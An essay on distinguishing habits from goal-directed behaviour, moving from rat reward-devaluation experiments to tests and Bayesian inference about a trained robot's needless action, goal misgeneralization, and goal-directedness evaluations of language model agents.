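Psychologists distinguish habits from goal-directed actions by changing the value of an action's result. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them a second food whether they pressed or not. They then made some rats averse to the earned food and the others averse to the free food. The first group pressed less than the second.

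The rats received no food during the test, so they could not learn by trial that pressing now brought something unpleasant. They had to combine what they knew about the lever with what they had since learned about the food. The comparison group had an equally strong aversion to the other food, which rules out a general loss of appetite as the explanation.

Longer training can make behavior less goal-directed. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016) describes a study by Adams in which moderately trained rats stopped pressing a lever for a devalued food but extensively trained rats continued. *Predictive representations* (2024) adds that behavior tends to stay goal-directed in complex tasks.

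A second test breaks the link between action and outcome. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a version in which the experimenter starts giving the reward regardless of what the animal does, and an animal that tracks the link acts less often. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) describe a harsher version in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, in which acting prevents the reward.

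Both tests have given disappointing results in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failed attempts to create habits through extended practice, and Molinero and colleagues report a disappointing result in their paper's title. *Stimulus control of habits* (Turner and Balleine, 2023) also points out that although sensitivity to these changes confirms that an action is goal-directed, insensitivity doesn't confirm that it is a habit. Researchers must also show that a particular stimulus triggers a particular response. Turner and Balleine taught rats two responses, each with its own signal but the same reward. The rats kept giving each response to its own signal, even after the reward lost its value.

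### The same tests on a trained policy

An experimenter could make the outcome worthless for the robot by telling it that nobody needs the box open. The policy must be able to use this information, which the experimenter can check by seeing whether the robot still lifts the lid. If it does, it has ignored what it was told, and the experimenter learns little about why it taps. The robot must also not be trained during the test, for the same reason that Adams and Dickinson withheld food.

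Breaking the link between an action and its outcome needs more adjustment, because a useless tap does not affect the outcome. The experimenter can only break the apparent link, for instance by letting the lid spring open several times before the robot touches it. A policy that receives only the current camera image cannot remember those runs, so it would keep tapping regardless of why it taps.

The experimenter can also make each tap delay the opening, first by a second and then by a minute. A result from psychology suggests that the size of the change matters. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* (Eder and Dignath, 2019) reviews experiments in which cues prompt an action. The tendency to act survived a partial loss in the outcome's value but not a severe one. The parallel is loose because those experiments made the outcome less valuable rather than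 delaying it.

If the policy can take in each change, the readings predict:

| Reading | Nobody needs the box open | The box has opened without a tap | Tapping becomes costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | Taps and lifts | Keeps tapping | Keeps tapping |
| Mistaken belief | Does neither | Lifts without tapping | Taps until the cost exceeds the value of an open box, then leaves the box alone |
| Valued action | Taps without lifting | Keeps tapping | Taps until the cost exceeds the value of a tap, then only lifts |
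| Cheap habit | Probably taps without lifting | Keeps tapping, at least at first | Soon stops tapping but still lifts |

An agent that values an action and one that repeats it out of habit because it takes little effort behave alike in the first two tests, so telling them apart depends on how much effort the action takes. An agent with a mistaken belief differs from both because it eventually gives up the box as well as the tap.

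The predictions for matching hold only if the demonstrations contain no similar change. If the demonstrators skipped the tap when they were in a hurry, a good clone would skip it too and could be mistaken for an agent that decides whether the tap is worth the time. Tests therefore need situations the demonstrators never faced. For example, researchers check whether a robot can achieve a demonstrated purpose with different objects. But an unfamiliar situation can also make a policy fail for reasons unrelated to its goals.

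### Why survival at high cost is better evidence

Suppose the four readings start out equally likely, at 25% each. The experimenter makes each tap cost one second, and the tap survives. The experimenter then raises the cost to a minute, and it survives again. Bayes' rule multiplies each reading's probability by the chance it gave to the observed result, then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. With invented but plausible chances, this gives:

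| Reading | Chance of surviving a one-second cost | Chance of then surviving a one-minute cost | Probability after the first result | Probability after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 95% | 95% | 26% | 41% |
| Mistaken belief | 95% | 70% | 26% | 31% |
| Valued action | 95% | 60% | 26% | 26% |
| Cheap habit | 85% | 5% | 23% | 2% |

Survival at one second multiplies the odds that the tap is a valued action rather than a low-effort habit by only 0.95/0.85, or about 1.1. Survival at one minute multiplies them by 0.60/0.05, or 12. If the tap had disappeared at one minute instead, the probability that it was a low-effort habit would have risen to 53%.

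Repeating the easy test doesn't make up for skipping the hard one. If the robot taps out of a habit that persists because it takes little time, it will probably tap in all twenty runs where tapping takes one second, so the runs after the first few add almost no evidence. Treating all twenty as independent would overstate the evidence, favoring a valued action over such a habit by about 9 to 1.

Varying how long the tap takes leaves three explanations plausible. Suppose the experimenter makes the tap take one second again and lets the robot see the box open without a tap, and the robot still taps. If the chance of that result is 10% under a mistaken belief, 95% under matching, 90% under a valued action and 85% under a habit that persists because the tap is quick, the probability of a mistaken belief falls to 5%. Matching rises to 58% and a valued action to 35%. Telling the robot that nobody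 needs the box open could then distinguish matching from a valued action, since only a matching robot should still lift the lid.

Equal starting probabilities are also a poor choice for a pure clone, for which matching should start well ahead.

### Observers who assume efficiency

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward from an agent's behavior. A common version assumes that the agent makes mistakes but chooses better actions exponentially more often, so that the odds of tapping are $e^{v/\beta}$, where $v$ is how much more valuable tapping is than not tapping and $\beta$ sets how noisy the choices are. An observer who sees the odds can solve for the value:

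$$v = \beta \log\frac{\pi(\text{tap})}{\pi(\text{no tap})}.$$

One example is the robot that began as a clone tapping in 80% of runs and then went through reward training with $\beta = 0.1$ and a penalty of 0.01 per tap. Its odds of tapping ended at 3.62 to 1. The observer infers $v = 0.1 \times \log 3.62 \approx 0.13$ and concludes that tapping is rewarded, although its true value is −0.01. The observer's model leaves out the 4-to-1 odds that cloning produced, so the observer attributes their effect to the reward. Dividing the observed odds by 4 before taking the logarithm gives the correct −0.01. A second robot built to maximize the mistaken reward might tap lids that were already open.

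People make a related mistake when they underestimate how much others act from habit. Gershman and colleagues showed 264 adults a map on which a person repeatedly took the same route home, then opened a shortcut. Of those who had seen two trips, 94% predicted that the person would take the shortcut, as did 86% of those who had seen eight. But Gershman and colleagues cite a study of virtual mazes in which most people who had repeated a route nine times missed half of the shortcuts that later opened. Observers do have a concept of habit, since 43% of those who had seen two trips and 57% of those who had seen eight used terms such as "routine" or "autopilot" to explain why the person had kept to the old route, once they learned that this had happened.

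A better statistical method may not solve the problem, according to Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide an agent into a reward $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns rewards into behavior, so that $p(R) = \pi$. Any policy fits at least these two pairs:

- A planner that ignores the reward and always produces $\pi$, with a reward of zero everywhere. This resembles matching.
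- A planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever $\pi$ does and 0 for anything else. This is a valued action in its purest form.

Both pairs predict the same behavior in every situation, so further observation can't decide between them. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either, because describing these strange pairs takes little more than describing the policy itself, while a realistic account of someone's biases and desires is usually longer. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the measure of simplicity depends on the choice of programming language, but they argue that the result holds for any reasonable language.

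This result also applies to the cost test. The test is informative only if we assume that a habit with little downside will stop when the downside grows, and the 5% in the Bayesian example represents that assumption. For people, we base such assumptions on judgments about what is reasonable. For a trained policy, researchers can also examine the loss, the demonstrations and the strength of any penalty, which someone observing only its behavior would not know.

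Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how far a demonstrator can depart from the standard models of behavior before the inferred reward becomes faulty. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) summarizes their theory as showing that a wrong model almost always gives a wrong reward. It also cites a later result for tasks with continuous actions, such as moving a robot's arm, in which a tiny error in the model can cause an almost arbitrarily large error in the reward.

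Considering several possible rewards helps to some extent. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025), which proposes a way to check the objectives of language models, estimates a probability distribution over rewards. A wide distribution shows that many rewards fit the same behavior. But the method still assumes a particular relationship between reward and choice, and if that assumption leaves out habit, the whole distribution can be wrong in the same direction.

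### Following a partner the wrong way

Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit colored spheres in an order that changed between episodes. Training rewarded it for each correct sphere and penalized it for wrong ones. A partner that knew the order was often present, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced this partner with one that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following and did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though its inputs included the falling reward.

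They call this *goal misgeneralization*, which means that an agent competently pursues a goal that worked in training but is wrong in the new setting. The agent still steered well around obstacles, so it had not simply broken down. But under their definition, an agent has a goal if one can view its behavior as doing some task well, even if the network doesn't represent the goal or want anything. "Its goal is to follow the partner" therefore describes the agent's path but doesn't establish which reading explains it.

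The bad partner closely resembles the test that breaks the link, since following stopped leading to reward and the agent could observe this. An agent that followed because of a mistaken belief should have stopped following if it could revise the belief. But following had always worked in training, so the agent had little reason to learn to use its reward to judge whether to trust its partner. Following was also never useless, because it helped in training and did harm in the test.

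Another of their experiments produced something closer to a vestigial action. Agents in a simple game collected apples while monsters chased them, and could pick up shields that destroyed a monster on contact. Agents trained on 25-step episodes, when monsters were nearly always present, kept seeking shields after the monsters were gone and collected fewer apples as a result. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, picked up shields only about as often as an agent moving at random once the monsters were gone.

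### Useless keys and blocked paths

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight language model, which had to cross a small grid to reach a goal. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs. In another grid, two equally short routes led to the goal, and one of them passed over a useless key. The model picked up that key in 67% of runs, whereas one would expect 50% if the key had no effect on its choice of route.

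Reaching the key took no extra steps in the grid with two routes, but apparently often required a detour in the other grid. The layouts differed, so this is only a rough test of how extra steps affect the behavior, but the model seems mildly attracted to the key and usually skips it when reaching it takes longer. This could be a habit that persists when it adds few steps, or a weak preference for keys. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

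They also tried to read the model's beliefs from its activations. In grids without keys, they decoded a map of where the model seemed to place itself, the goal and the walls. On average, 58% of its wrong moves would have been right on the decoded map, which suggests many errors came from mistaken beliefs. But the decoded maps were blurry, and a wrong move can fit a wrong map by chance. In most conditions, the model's moves fitted the real grid better than the decoded one.

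Sometimes the model had the right information and didn't act on it. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe three cases in which the same model walked into a wall, even though it correctly reported that direction as blocked when asked separately. They estimate how much value each action loses compared with the best action given the model's decoded beliefs. This loss fell from 0.47 before the model reasoned to 0.27 afterward, even though the decoded beliefs became less certain. They inferred the values using inverse reinforcement learning, and those values predicted only 45% of new actions after reasoning, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. The estimate therefore can't establish why any single action went wrong.

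Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure how fully an agent uses its abilities toward a given goal. If the agent's average return is $\bar R$, random behavior would earn $\bar R_0$ and full use of its abilities would earn $\bar R_c$, its goal-directedness is

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\bar R - \bar R_0}{\bar R_c - \bar R_0}.$$

Most of the models Everitt and colleagues tested scored below 1. For example, models could estimate the height of a simulated block well when that was the whole task, but took too few measurements when it was one step in building a tower. A needless tap that doesn't hurt performance would not lower this score, so an agent can be fully goal-directed by this measure and still perform a ritual every time. The team also considered counting repeated measurements as a sign of persistence, but warned that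 a language model can get stuck repeating itself, so the count does not distinguish habit from deliberate effort.

Another way to learn an agent's goal is to ask it. In experiments on goal drift, *Technical Report* (2025) found that agents' stated goals generally matched their behavior. The longer an agent had first spent pursuing something else as a means to its assigned goal, the further both its actions and its stated goals drifted from the assigned one. Long training has a loosely similar effect on rats. But an accurate answer need not control the agent's next action, as with the model that reported a blocked path and took it anyway.

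### The wasp's reputation

Observers can also make the opposite mistake and see more flexible behavior as a mindless routine. The standard example is the digger wasp *Sphex*, which drags a paralyzed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes inside, then comes out to pull it in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and goes in again. In the popular version, she will do this forever. The writer Douglas Hofstadter coined "sphexish" for such behavior, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett used the story for decades.

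In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) traced the story to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who reported in 1879 that he had moved one wasp's cricket forty times with the same result. In another colony of the same species, Fabre found that the wasps dragged the cricket straight in after a few attempts. George and Elizabeth Peckham later found that an American wasp did so after four to seven repetitions. A popular science book of 1931 included Fabre's story and the Peckhams' result in the same paragraph. Dean Wooldridge, whose 1963 version made the story famous among cognitive scientists, cited that book but left out the Peckhams' result.

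In the largest test Keijzer describes, Jane Brockmann moved the prey of 31 wasps up to 15 times. Twelve wasps repeated the visit to the end, ten broke the loop, five gave up looking for their prey and four did not finish for other reasons. The repeated visit may also have a use. Walter Teschner found that some wasps of a related genus use it to turn around, so they can come out head first and seize the prey. Brockmann thought going in again was probably an adaptation to prey that easily gets stuck when the wasp pulls it in backward.

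The forty repetitions came from one wasp in a species whose colonies behaved differently, and the "pointless" step may have had a purpose. The same could be true of a robot that taps forty times in a row. Policies trained on the same demonstrations from different random starting points may respond differently as the penalty for an action rises, so a test of one policy is weak evidence about the others.
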